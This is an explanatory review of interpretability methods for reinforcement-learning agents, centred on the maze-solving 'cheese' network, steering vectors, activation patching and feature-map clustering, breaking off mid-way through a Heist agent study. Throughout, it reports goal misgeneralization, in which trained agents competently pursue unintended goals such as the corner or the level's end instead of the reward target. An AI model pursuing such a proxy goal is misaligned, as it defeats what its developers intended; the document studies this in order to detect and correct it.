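# Do interpretability methods developed on small grid-world agents work on multimodal, first-person and non-image reinforcement-learning agents?

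## What would it mean for an interpretability method to transfer?

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn inputs into outputs and what information they hold along the way. Most of this work concerns image classifiers and language models. A smaller branch studies agents, which are programs that act in an environment. One of its best-known subjects is a network that steers a mouse through a two-dimensional maze towards cheese. Researchers found signals inside the network that track the cheese, and they could partly redirect the mouse by editing those signals. The maze is convenient for this work because one small picture from above shows the whole world. It is much less clear whether the same methods work on an agent that sees a three-dimensional world in first person, combines camera images with written instructions, or receives no picture at all.

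### Agents and their networks

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In the loop that OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* describes, the agent receives a full or partial observation of the world at every step and then picks an action. The environment changes in response and sometimes returns a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm makes actions that led to reward more likely. The maze agent, for instance, earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. A rollout is one recorded run of an agent in its environment. Some agents, especially robots, learn wholly or partly by imitation, in which the algorithm trains them to reproduce recorded demonstrations and doesn't require a reward.

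The policy network is the neural network that turns what the agent observes into probabilities or values for its next action. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one that takes a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of a maze on a 25 by 25 grid and outputs probabilities for five actions (up, down, left, right, do nothing). Training sets the network's 3.5 million parameters, or weights, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with each new image. Most of the tools below read or alter activations.

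In an image-processing network, many activations come from convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the picture. At each stop it multiplies every weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. Take a toy maze in which 1 marks a wall, 0 a corridor and 3 the cheese:

$$
\text{maze}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1&1\\1&0&0&3&1\\1&0&1&1&1\\1&0&0&0&1\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
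\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\-1&2&-1\\0&-1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

With its centre on the cheese, the filter yields 2 × 3 for the middle square, minus 1 for each of the three walls around it, which comes to 3. One square to the left it yields −5. Networks commonly follow a convolution with a step that turns negative results into zero, and after that step the nine results are

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&0&3\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}
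$$

Each number here is an activation, and the whole grid is a channel. A feature map is the grid drawn as a picture, with large numbers bright. The 3 is where the cheese is, and the 1 is a small false positive caused by the end of a wall. If the cheese moves to the bottom-right corner of the corridor, the 3 moves to the bottom-right corner of the map. This property is called spatial alignment, which means that a position in a grid of activations corresponds to a fixed position in the environment. A real layer applies many filters and so has many channels. The layer that Mini and colleagues examined most closely has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations per image.

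### Tools that describe

The simplest method is to look at feature maps. A researcher plots the same channel's activations for several mazes that differ only in where the cheese is, and checks whether a bright spot moves with the cheese. Because the researcher judges this by eye, the method needs activations that make sense as a picture.

A saliency map is a heatmap that shows how sensitive an output is to each input pixel. For the output "probability of going up", it might highlight the cheese and the wall just above the mouse. The map is usually computed from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each pixel. It doesn't show how the network represents those pixels or uses them in later layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that different saliency methods can give quite different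 maps for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the parameters of the network they are supposed to explain.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For example, researchers could record activations $h$ from a thousand mazes, label each maze by whether the cheese is in the left or right half, and fit weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$ predicts the label, where $g$ converts the raw score into a class. If the probe succeeds on new mazes, the information is present in the activations, but later layers may not use it. A probe can also succeed because it is flexible or because it detects something that happens to correlate with the label, so careful researchers also fit the same probe to random labels and report the difference in accuracy.

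A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Suppose a single activation in the maze agent rises both near cheese and near dead ends. An SAE might rewrite the layer's activations so that "cheese nearby" and "dead end ahead" become separate features, with thousands of others at zero. In its standard form, training minimises

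$$
\|h-D(z)\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1,\qquad z=E(h),
$$

where $E$ encodes the activations $h$ into features $z$ and $D$ turns the features back into activations. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises having much active at once. Nothing in this formula mentions the agent's behaviour, and Barez and colleagues caution that many of the resulting features may play no causal part in the network, or be illusory.

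Feature maps, probes and SAEs therefore show correlations between activations and things in the world. Saliency is a borderline case because a gradient describes how the output responds to changes in the input, but only tiny ones, and it doesn't describe the internal steps.

### Tools that intervene

To show causation inside the network, a researcher has to change something there and watch what the agent does.

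Ablation sets an activation or a component to zero, or to its average, to see what depends on it. Suppose the mouse reaches the cheese in 80 of 100 mazes, but in only 20 after one channel is ablated. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the share of performance that is lost, here 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. Their sufficiency score measures how much performance remains when the channel is kept and everything else is replaced with reference values. Both scores need to be compared with those of random components of the same size, because damaging any part of a network may reduce its performance. If ablating the channel doesn't reduce performance, the channel may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may hold the same information.

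Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see what they cause. Take two copies of a maze, one with the cheese on the left and one with the cheese on the right, and copy a single channel from the "right" run into the "left" run. If the mouse now heads right, that channel carries the location of the cheese in a form the rest of the network uses. In symbols, the effect of patching a component $S$ is

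$$
s_S(x)=M\big(f(x)\big)-M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow\tilde h_S]})\big),
$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the input, $\tilde h_S$ the imported activations and $M$ whatever aspect of the output one cares about, such as the probability of going left. Mini and colleagues call the procedure resampling.

A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to or subtracted from a network's activations to change its behaviour without retraining. Mini and colleagues built a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. The intervention is $h'=h+\alpha v$, where $h$ is the original activations, $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. A negative $\alpha$ should make the mouse pursue cheese less. Successful steering is evidence that the pattern influences behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how, because Barez and colleagues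 note that one vector may disturb several features at once or act through a pathway the agent does not normally use.

In practice, researchers use the two kinds of tool together. They form a hypothesis with a probe or a feature map, then test it with an ablation or a patch. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues did this with an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. They edited the network based on their analysis, then checked which hazards the edited agents failed on.

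### Why look for goals inside an agent

CoinRun also provides the standard example of behaviour that makes people want to study an agent's internals. The player runs through a level from left to right, dodging enemies and obstacles, to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran the course competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

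This is goal misgeneralization: an agent competently pursuing an unintended goal in situations unlike its training. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new environment, it earns little of the intended reward and its trajectories $\tau$ are more probable under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward than under a mixture of unoptimized "devices", so that $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that walked efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge by eye.

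The cause is an ambiguity in training. When the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, but this fix requires knowing which ambiguity to remove. It is also hard to predict which goal the agent will learn. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a mouse for reaching a yellow line. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

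The cheese example follows the same pattern as the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the top-right corner, and it kept heading for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini and colleagues analysed a related network, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. This network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. If researchers could tell from its activations which of the two it was pursuing, they would not need to wait for it to fail.

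Agents of this type have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values to positions right against the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached it. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin. A goal found in a network may therefore not be the one that drives its actions, which is a good reason to insist on interventions.

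### Three levels of transfer

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) distinguishes the transfer of methods to other kinds of network from the transfer of conclusions, and treats both as open questions. For agents, it helps to split the conclusions into two kinds, which gives three levels of transfer.

**At the first level of transfer, the method runs on the new agent** and produces an output. Linear probes meet this standard easily because they need only activations and labels. Viewing feature maps is harder because the activations must form a grid that can sensibly be drawn.

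**At the second level of transfer, the same kind of structure turns up in both agents.** For example, if the maze agent has channels that track cheese, a robot might have a component that tracks the cup it is reaching for. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where separately trained networks arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns, from strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They find better support for the weak form. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which two mechanisms might correspond: what they do, where in the network they sit, when in training they appear, how they connect to other components, and what region of weight space they occupy. Two mechanisms can match in some of these respects and differ in others. Trott studied attention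 heads, the components of a language model that draw information from other words in a text, and followed those that attend to the immediately preceding word. Across nine training runs at each of four model sizes, these heads emerged at about the same point in training, but their position in the network varied a good deal more. For agents, two mechanisms must at least do the same thing to count as the same, and that is usually all that anyone has tested.

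At **level three**, the researcher uses the finding to predict the agent's behaviour, or to change it in an intended way, in a setting that played no part in the analysis. In a fair test, the prediction should be more accurate than one made from watching the agent, and the edit should work better than a random edit of equal size.

Success at level two does not guarantee success at level three. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a comparison of language models, reports that the models' internal representations scored 0.875 before the point of decision and 0.274 after it, on a standard similarity index where 1 means identical. It also reports that some shared features were not causal and some causal features were not shared. A method can also succeed at level three without succeeding at level two. For example, a steering vector may change an agent's behaviour although nobody has found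 anything in that agent resembling the maze agent's channels.

### How other tasks differ from the maze

According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The maze is narrow in at least seven ways. Harder tasks often change several of them at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one change.

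| Property | The maze agent | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of view | Every image shows the whole maze | The agent observes only part of the world at a time |
| Viewpoint | Fixed, from above | First-person: the image comes from the agent's own position and shifts as it moves |
| Modalities (kinds of input) | Images only | Several, as in vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images, an instruction and usually body sensors |
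| Form of input | A picture | Possibly no picture, only a list of measurements or symbols |
| Memory | None; the network processes each image afresh | A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one time step to the next; a transformer policy processes its inputs as a sequence of tokens linked by attention |
| Size | 3.5 million parameters | Up to billions |
| Actions | Five discrete choices | Often continuous quantities, such as how far to turn each joint |

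## What was found inside the maze-solving agent, and what made it findable?

The mouse that sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner is controlled by one of fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues trained on mazes. During training for network *n*, the cheese could appear anywhere in the top-right *n* by *n* squares. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network with *n* = 5. It has 15 convolutional layers and was trained on 100,000 randomly generated mazes for 200 million steps. By the end of training, it reached the cheese almost every time. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the game surrounds the smaller ones with extra wall so that the picture always shows a grid of the same size.

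### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Before examining the network's internals, Mini and colleagues checked whether its choices follow a pattern. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner overlap at first and then split at what they call the decision square. They sampled 10,000 mazes, ran the mouse once in each, and discarded mazes that had no decision square or had the cheese in the region where it was placed during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

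They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability, in this case the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese. The regression used three measurements:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

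A larger value of any of them makes the mouse less likely to get the cheese. The regression correctly predicted whether the mouse would get the cheese in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

Training favours short routes, so an ideal mouse would respond to the walking distance from the decision square to the cheese, not the straight-line distance in the image. Mini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that visual closeness helps to trigger the pursuit of cheese. The evidence for this is weaker than the overall accuracy suggests. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.89), and dropping the straight-line distance only reduces accuracy to 81.7%. When the team repeated the regression on the networks from *n* = 3 to *n* = 15, the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three of the thirteen and slightly positive in one. The cheese's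 distance from the corner matters a lot more, since accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese far from the corner.

The paper describes this as a network with several goals that depend on context. That goes a little beyond the statistics, because a single rule such as "prefer cheese near the corner" would produce the same pattern. In some mazes the mouse also goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and settles well below the corner instead. In the March 2023 forum post that first described the project, Mini and colleagues admit that they had dismissed such runs as exceptions because they expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal.

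### Eleven channels out of 128

The network processes a picture in three blocks of layers, and each block begins by reducing the resolution. The layer with the 128 channels is in the middle of the second block. Each activation there corresponds to a 4-by-4-pixel patch, about one and a half maze squares across.

The team found this layer by trial in their first experiment. They subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and picked the one where the result looked interesting, as Turner, who supervised the project, explains in the follow-up post *Maze-solving agents* (2023). Peli Grietzer, another team member, then looked through the channels that the vector had changed. Channel 55 was positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved with the cheese. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to cheese in dozens of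 mazes.

The researchers inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven in which a bright spot follows the cheese. They used no numerical threshold, so someone else might have chosen a slightly different set. More importantly, this method misses any channel that encodes the cheese's position in some other form.

### Swapping activations between mazes

A bright spot that follows the cheese may still have no effect on the mouse. Mini and colleagues therefore tested a stricter hypothesis, that the eleven channels influence the mouse only by carrying the cheese's location. If this is right, copying in these channels from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behaviour. If the cheese in the other maze is somewhere else, the mouse should act as though its own cheese had moved there.

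Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. Even if the hypothesis were completely right, the first figure could be below 100%, because a new cheese location often calls for the same turn at the fork. The 11% is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, which predicts zero. Mini and colleagues accept that the channels also weakly carry information other than the cheese's location.

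A broader version of the test is less flattering. Here the researchers measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes, and they included eleven randomly chosen channels as a control:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

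Only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese is elsewhere, which supports the hypothesis. But their effect is 0.88% even when the cheese stays put, which is about 70% of the 1.26% when it is elsewhere and more than the effect of random channels. The paper suggests that the team may have picked channels with a strong influence in general. It also notes that an average over all squares can hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice. The result at decision squares fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

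### Changing one number

If channel 55 indicates where the cheese is, then writing a false location into it should redirect the mouse. The researchers set a single activation in the channel to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation. They chose which activation to set by scaling the target's position in the 25 by 25 maze down to the channel's 16 by 16 grid. They tuned the value of +5.5 by hand on one maze, and it is much higher than the value of about 0.6 that real cheese produces.

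The mouse often went to the chosen spot and ignored the real cheese, most reliably when the target was in the upper right. In a reply on the forum post, a team member estimated off the cuff that, in the largest mazes, using all eleven channels worked 50% of the time for the top left corner and about 14% for the bottom right. The team also tried replacing the whole of channel 55 with a constant negative background and one positive peak. This redirected the mouse about as well, so the peak seems to cause most of the effect.

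To put numbers on such edits, Mini and colleagues defined the normalized path probability. Take the shortest path from the start to a target square $k$ steps away, and let $p_1, \dots, p_k$ be the probabilities that the mouse takes the correct step at each square along it. The score is their geometric mean:

$$
P=(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_k)^{1/k}.
$$ Suppose a target is three steps away and the mouse takes the correct steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36, which is the chance of walking straight there, and its cube root is about 0.71.

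Taking the root makes scores for near and far targets comparable. A mouse that takes each correct step with probability 0.8 scores 0.8 whether the target is 3 or 30 steps away, but its chance of taking 30 correct steps in a row is only about 0.1%. The score therefore measures how likely the mouse is to move towards a target at a typical step, not how often it arrives.

For this measurement, the researchers removed the cheese and aimed the mouse at each open square in turn. On 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a weaker value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. Part of each score is not due to the edit, since the unedited mouse already scores well on squares along its habitual route to the top right. Scores fell as targets got further from that route, but at every distance they were higher with the edit than without it.

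Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the eleven channels. This is likely, given how they chose the channels, but the gap doesn't prove it. The edits crudely imitated the effect of real cheese on a channel with one abnormally large number, and a more faithful imitation in the same eleven channels might have closed some of the gap. Little is known about what happens downstream of these channels, although *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023) later found channels in the last convolutional layer that amount to "go up" or "go right".

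### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The cheese vector doesn't require anyone to find a channel, because it changes the whole layer at once. Write $h(m,c,a)$ for the layer's activations when the maze has layout $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $a$. Let $s$ be the starting square and $\varnothing$ mean that there is no cheese. Then

$$
v_{\text{cheese}}=h(m,c,s)-h(m,\varnothing,s),
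$$

and the researchers add $\alpha\,v_{\text{cheese}}$ to $h(m,c,a)$ wherever the mouse is. With $\alpha=-1$ and the mouse still on its starting square, the two cheese terms cancel and the result is exactly what the network would compute without cheese. This is true by arithmetic and shows nothing about the network. The experiment becomes informative once the mouse moves, because the researchers keep subtracting the vector from the starting square although the picture has changed.

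Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 over 100 mazes, and the mouse usually went to the top right instead. Random numbers of similar size made the mouse move incoherently, so subtracting the vector didn't merely damage the network. Adding the vector ($\alpha=+1$) did almost nothing.

Grietzer proposed that the vector hides the cheese at one location rather than weakening a general motivation to seek cheese. If the network already detects the cheese well, adding another "cheese here" signal would make no difference. The hypothesis also predicts that a vector from one maze should work in another if the cheese is in the same place. The team found that it does, regardless of the wall layout, as long as the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. A vector from a maze with cheese elsewhere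 had no effect. In several mazes, the vector made the mouse behave almost exactly as if the cheese had been removed from the image. In a few it did not, so the hypothesis is a good approximation of what the vector does but not a complete account.

Turner then looked for a vector that would draw the mouse to the corner. Earlier attempts to find vectors for anything other than cheese had failed. This one started from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more attracted to the top right when a corridor reaches further into that corner. If $m'$ is the original maze with such a corridor opened up, the top-right vector is

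$$
v_{\text{corner}}=h(m',c,s)-h(m,c,s).
$$

Adding the vector made the mouse go to the extreme top right in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. The effect was minor at half strength and large at full strength. In one maze, raising the strength to five times added little more. At twenty times, the action probabilities broke down. Smaller mazes usually responded less. Subtracting the vector had practically no effect, the reverse of what happened with the cheese vector.

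The top-right vector also transferred between mazes, with one exception. A vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one, probably because the game places a small maze in the middle of the picture, where its top-right corner is near the centre of the grid. If so, the vector encodes a position in the picture rather than the general idea of a corner. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner.

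The cheese vector also worked on nearly all of the other fourteen networks. Before testing them, Turner gave 80% odds that it would clearly work on at least seven. The mouse trained with cheese only in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to subtract. The result for *n* = 2 was ambiguous because that mouse rarely goes out of its way for cheese. Turner notes that adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in at least one of the other networks, so the asymmetry between adding and subtracting isn't universal.

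### A goal, or a belief about the cheese?

Mini and colleagues call the eleven channels representations of a goal, and the forum post presents channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivations". A reader objected that the channel could instead encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's beliefs about the maze rather than its goal, and channel 55 changes when the cheese moves. A false belief about the cheese's location would redirect the mouse just as a changed goal would.

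One of the researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that pulls the agent towards some region of the maze, which depends on the cheese's location if there is any cheese. On this view, channel 55 is part of the motivation because it contributes to that pull. Any motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motivation on their own, so it would be a mistake to keep searching for a separate motivational component. The team also used the term because channels such as 42 and 88, which both respond to the cheese's location, seem to encourage the agent to pursue it under slightly different conditions, which a plain record of location would not do.

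The reader accepted that motivation is made of simpler parts, but worried that editing beliefs would not reliably control a more capable agent that makes complicated plans. In such an agent, the reader argued, a given false belief would not dependably lead to a general type of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Other parts of the agent might give that control, and the reader would reserve the word "values" for them. The researcher agreed that edits like these would not be a practical way to control a very advanced system, and said that the main interest was in how training produces motivations.

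Most of the evidence from the maze favours the reader's description. The cheese vector is specific to a location, and subtracting it acts much like deleting the cheese. The top-right vector may work in a similar way. Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going to the corner. If so, subtracting it should lower that priority, but it doesn't. The vector may instead signal an open corridor in the corner. Adding it would then matter in a maze without that corridor, and subtracting it would change little because there is no corridor to hide. The same reasoning explains why subtracting the cheese vector works but adding it doesn't, because the cheese is already there. This is only a conjecture, and the network in which adding the cheese vector did have an effect is some evidence against it.

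The maze results can't show whether an edit changes the mouse's belief about where the cheese is or its goal, because this mouse never has a reason to avoid cheese. An agent that sought cheese in some episodes and avoided it in others would allow a proper test. Editing its belief should make it seek or avoid the new location, whereas editing its goal should switch it between seeking and avoiding.

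### What the maze supplied for free

These methods took little effort, in large part because of the maze itself. The cheese vector was the first edit the team tried on the first network they loaded.

Reading the channels by eye depended on their spatial alignment with the maze. The camera is fixed above the maze, so each square always occupies the same pixels, and convolution keeps information from nearby pixels together. By the layer with the eleven channels, a pixel in the top-left corner can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel. A bright spot is therefore easy to match to a place in the maze, and a researcher can tell which activation to change to move it. Without this alignment, researchers would not have known where to make the +5.5 edit.

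The fixed camera also matters for the steering vectors. The researchers computed each cheese vector from the starting square and kept using it as the mouse moved, which can work because the cheese stays at the same point in the picture. In CoinRun, a platform game, objects shift across the picture as the player runs. Mini and colleagues report in the forum post that Turner initially gave 70% odds that simple vectors would work as well as the edit that made a CoinRun agent blind to buzzsaws. Turner lowered this to 40% after realising that the buzzsaw moves in the visual field, then raised it to 60% after further results.

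Each picture also shows the complete state of the game, and the network has no memory, so its choice of action depends only on that picture. Researchers can therefore copy in activations from another maze without accounting for information stored from earlier steps or estimates of places outside the picture.

To compare the agent's activations with and without cheese, the team needed two scenes that were otherwise identical, and a maze editor produced them instantly. Removing a cup from a photograph of a kitchen would also remove its shadow and reveal whatever was behind it, so the difference in activations would include those changes too.

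Measuring the results was also easy, because the researchers could put the mouse on every open square and record what it would do there, without waiting for it to reach that square. According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, squares with two even coordinates are always open and squares with two odd coordinates are always wall. A full-sized maze therefore has 169 guaranteed open squares. Because there are no loops or sealed-off areas, exactly 168 more open squares connect them. Running the network 337 times, once for each open square, gives the mouse's entire policy for a given maze and cheese position. The absence of loops also means that there is exactly one shortest path between any two open squares, which decision squares and normalized path probability both rely on.

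The agent can move in only four directions, so one arrow per square can summarise its policy. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of going right minus that of going left, and its vertical part is the probability of going up minus that of going down. A map of these arrows let the team see the effect of an edit at a glance. A robot arm that turns several joints by continuous amounts has no equally simple map.

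Finally, the mouse has one short task involving one object, and the episode ends when it reaches that object. The researchers also knew from the training set-up that the cheese and the top-right corner were likely goals to look for in the network. An agent with a list of subtasks might represent its current target, the next one and several irrelevant objects at once, and comparing a single pair of pictures wouldn't separate them.

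Some of the techniques depend on these conveniences more than others. Finding channels by eye and editing a single activation rely heavily on the overhead picture. A contrast vector needs only access to the activations and a pair of inputs that differ in the relevant respect, so Turner conjectured that the method would work even on language models, where there is no picture.

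## Where does inspecting feature maps by hand fail, even in two-dimensional games?

The maze agent's cheese channels are easy to read because each one looks like a map of the maze with a bright spot on the cheese. Most of the network doesn't look like this. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined successively deeper layers of the same network and were already having trouble interpreting the feature maps by the second convolutional layer.

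### Colouring in the maze network

The first layer's feature maps are simple, with high activations at walls, paths or corners, depending on the channel. No map stands out for the mouse or the cheese, although each is a unique object. Slightly deeper, several maps peak just below the mouse, but none peaks at the cheese. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the network had learned to ignore the cheese because it always appeared in a similar place during training, or whether the cheese only shows up in later layers. The second explanation seems more likely, because the cheese channels are much deeper in the network.

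Looking at channels one at a time can also hide things. Trim and Grayston compare it to block printing, where each carved block adds one colour and no single block shows the whole image. The maze picture has three channels (red, green and blue), and it takes all three to see that its pixels come in only four colours: dark brown, light brown, yellow and grey. Perhaps the 64 channels of the first layer would also reduce to a few "colours" if someone looked at them together. Their method has four steps:

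1. For each position in the layer's grid, list its activations in all the channels. In the first layer this gives 64 numbers, which define a point in a 64-dimensional space.
2. Run a clustering algorithm, which groups points that lie close together.
3. Give each group a colour and paint it back onto the grid. This produces one picture instead of 64. An interactive tool called PixCol shows it beside an earlier layer, so that the researcher can work out what each group stands for.
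4. Inspect the cloud of points in a second tool, NDSP, which can rotate it on screen, and correct the grouping by hand.

This worked well in the first layer, where the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. The method therefore recovered two objects that no single map had picked out. Each type of corner split into four groups, perhaps because a 3 by 3 filter meets a corner from four positions. One type seemed to be an exception until the researchers found that the algorithm had merged two neighbouring groups, which they separated by hand.

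Clustering already failed on the mouse, because its pixels lie far from all the others and from one another. Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by joining the closest points, left each mouse pixel in a group of its own. K-means, which divides the points among a fixed number of centres, scattered the mouse pixels among unrelated groups.

In the second convolutional layer, the group for the floor disappeared and the group for upper right corners no longer lined up with the actual corners. The mouse's group spread into the corridors. Trim and Grayston tentatively compare this spread to a flood fill, which explores a maze by spreading outwards from one point. They say they do not fully understand this layer.

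The researchers then skipped ahead to the layer that contains channel 55, eight convolutional layers into the network. There, hierarchical clustering put most of the grid into one group and each remaining position into its own group. K-means and manual grouping produced patchy pictures that they could not interpret.

Clustering has trouble partly because the points are much denser in some regions than in others, so no single distance threshold suits them all. There are also few points at the deeper layer, where one maze supplies only 256 in 128 dimensions, compared with 4,096 in 64 dimensions at the first layer. A more basic problem is that clustering assigns each position to a single group. This is reasonable for a pixel, which is either wall or floor, but an activation deep in the network may depend on a nearby wall, the cheese and the way out all at once. Ten independent yes-or-no properties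 would make 1,024 possible groups. Trim and Grayston raise a version of this explanation, suggesting that the layer may store different facts along separate directions, in which case drawing it as an image could stop making sense. They also suggest that the network may be discarding useless details, such as short dead ends.

Mini and colleagues got further with the same layer because they asked a narrower question, namely which maps changed when the cheese moved.

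### Direction channels and the wrong corner

In the last convolutional layer, looking at the maps is nearly useless, even when the channel has a clear meaning. The follow-up project that found the "go up" and "go right" channels there began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, which determined whether the route to the cheese led up or right. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two. Its high values occur only around the mouse, so their location reveals little, and the useful information is in the sum over the whole map. Across eight rotated versions of the two mazes, the sum was above 35 in the two where the route led up and at most 10.4 in the other six.

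When the cheese was in its usual region at the top right, a sum above 30 meant the route to it almost certainly led up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the mazes where the sum was that high, but it usually didn't find the cheese. Channel 73 did the same for "right". With the cheese outside its usual region, a high sum came with a move to the right 98% of the time, although the cheese lay that way only 33% of the time. High sums in these channels therefore still predicted the mouse's move but no longer reliably indicated the route to the cheese. This locates part of the goal misgeneralization in particular channels, but the project did not find out why they respond to the route to the corner.

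An ablation confirmed that channel 121 influences the mouse. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, setting the channel to zero raised the share of runs that reached the cheese from 40% to 52%. This is weak evidence that the ablation repaired the mouse's goal, because removing almost any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. Many other channels also carry directions. In one of the original mazes, the mouse would still have gone to the cheese with sixteen of them ablated.

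Other researchers have studied misgeneralization by training many agents and comparing their behaviour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed up Langosco and colleagues' finding that a mouse agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified maze and traced the preference for colour to how the agents learn to detect the goal object.

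Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach a coloured shape, and then trained some of them to reach another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unlike anything in its training. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas colour mattered more with the gem and the line. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. Using additional agents, Brown and Young fitted a small model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone, and it also worked for types of training it had not been fitted to. Anyone who predicts an agent's goal from its feature maps should therefore compare the result with a forecast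 made without inspecting the network.

### Several targets in the same channels

The maze has only one target, while Heist, another game in the Procgen collection of randomly generated games, has up to four. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the matching locks and reach a gem. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* (published in April 2026), a master's student at the University of Cape Town looked for the equivalent of cheese channels in an agent that plays Heist. The student used a network with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen so that there would be less to analyse. The agent mastered the game after training for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels.

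In the first experiment, the agent walked once through a T-shaped maze. At every step, the student made four versions of the picture that differed only in the object at the end of the corridor, and recorded each channel's average activation for each version. If the network had one channel per object, changing the object should have activated a different channel. Instead, the same channels were active at different strengths. A channel's four curves over time were almost parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, the last convolutional layer. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the four pictures are identical apart from one small object, so much of the rise and fall would be the same in almost any network.

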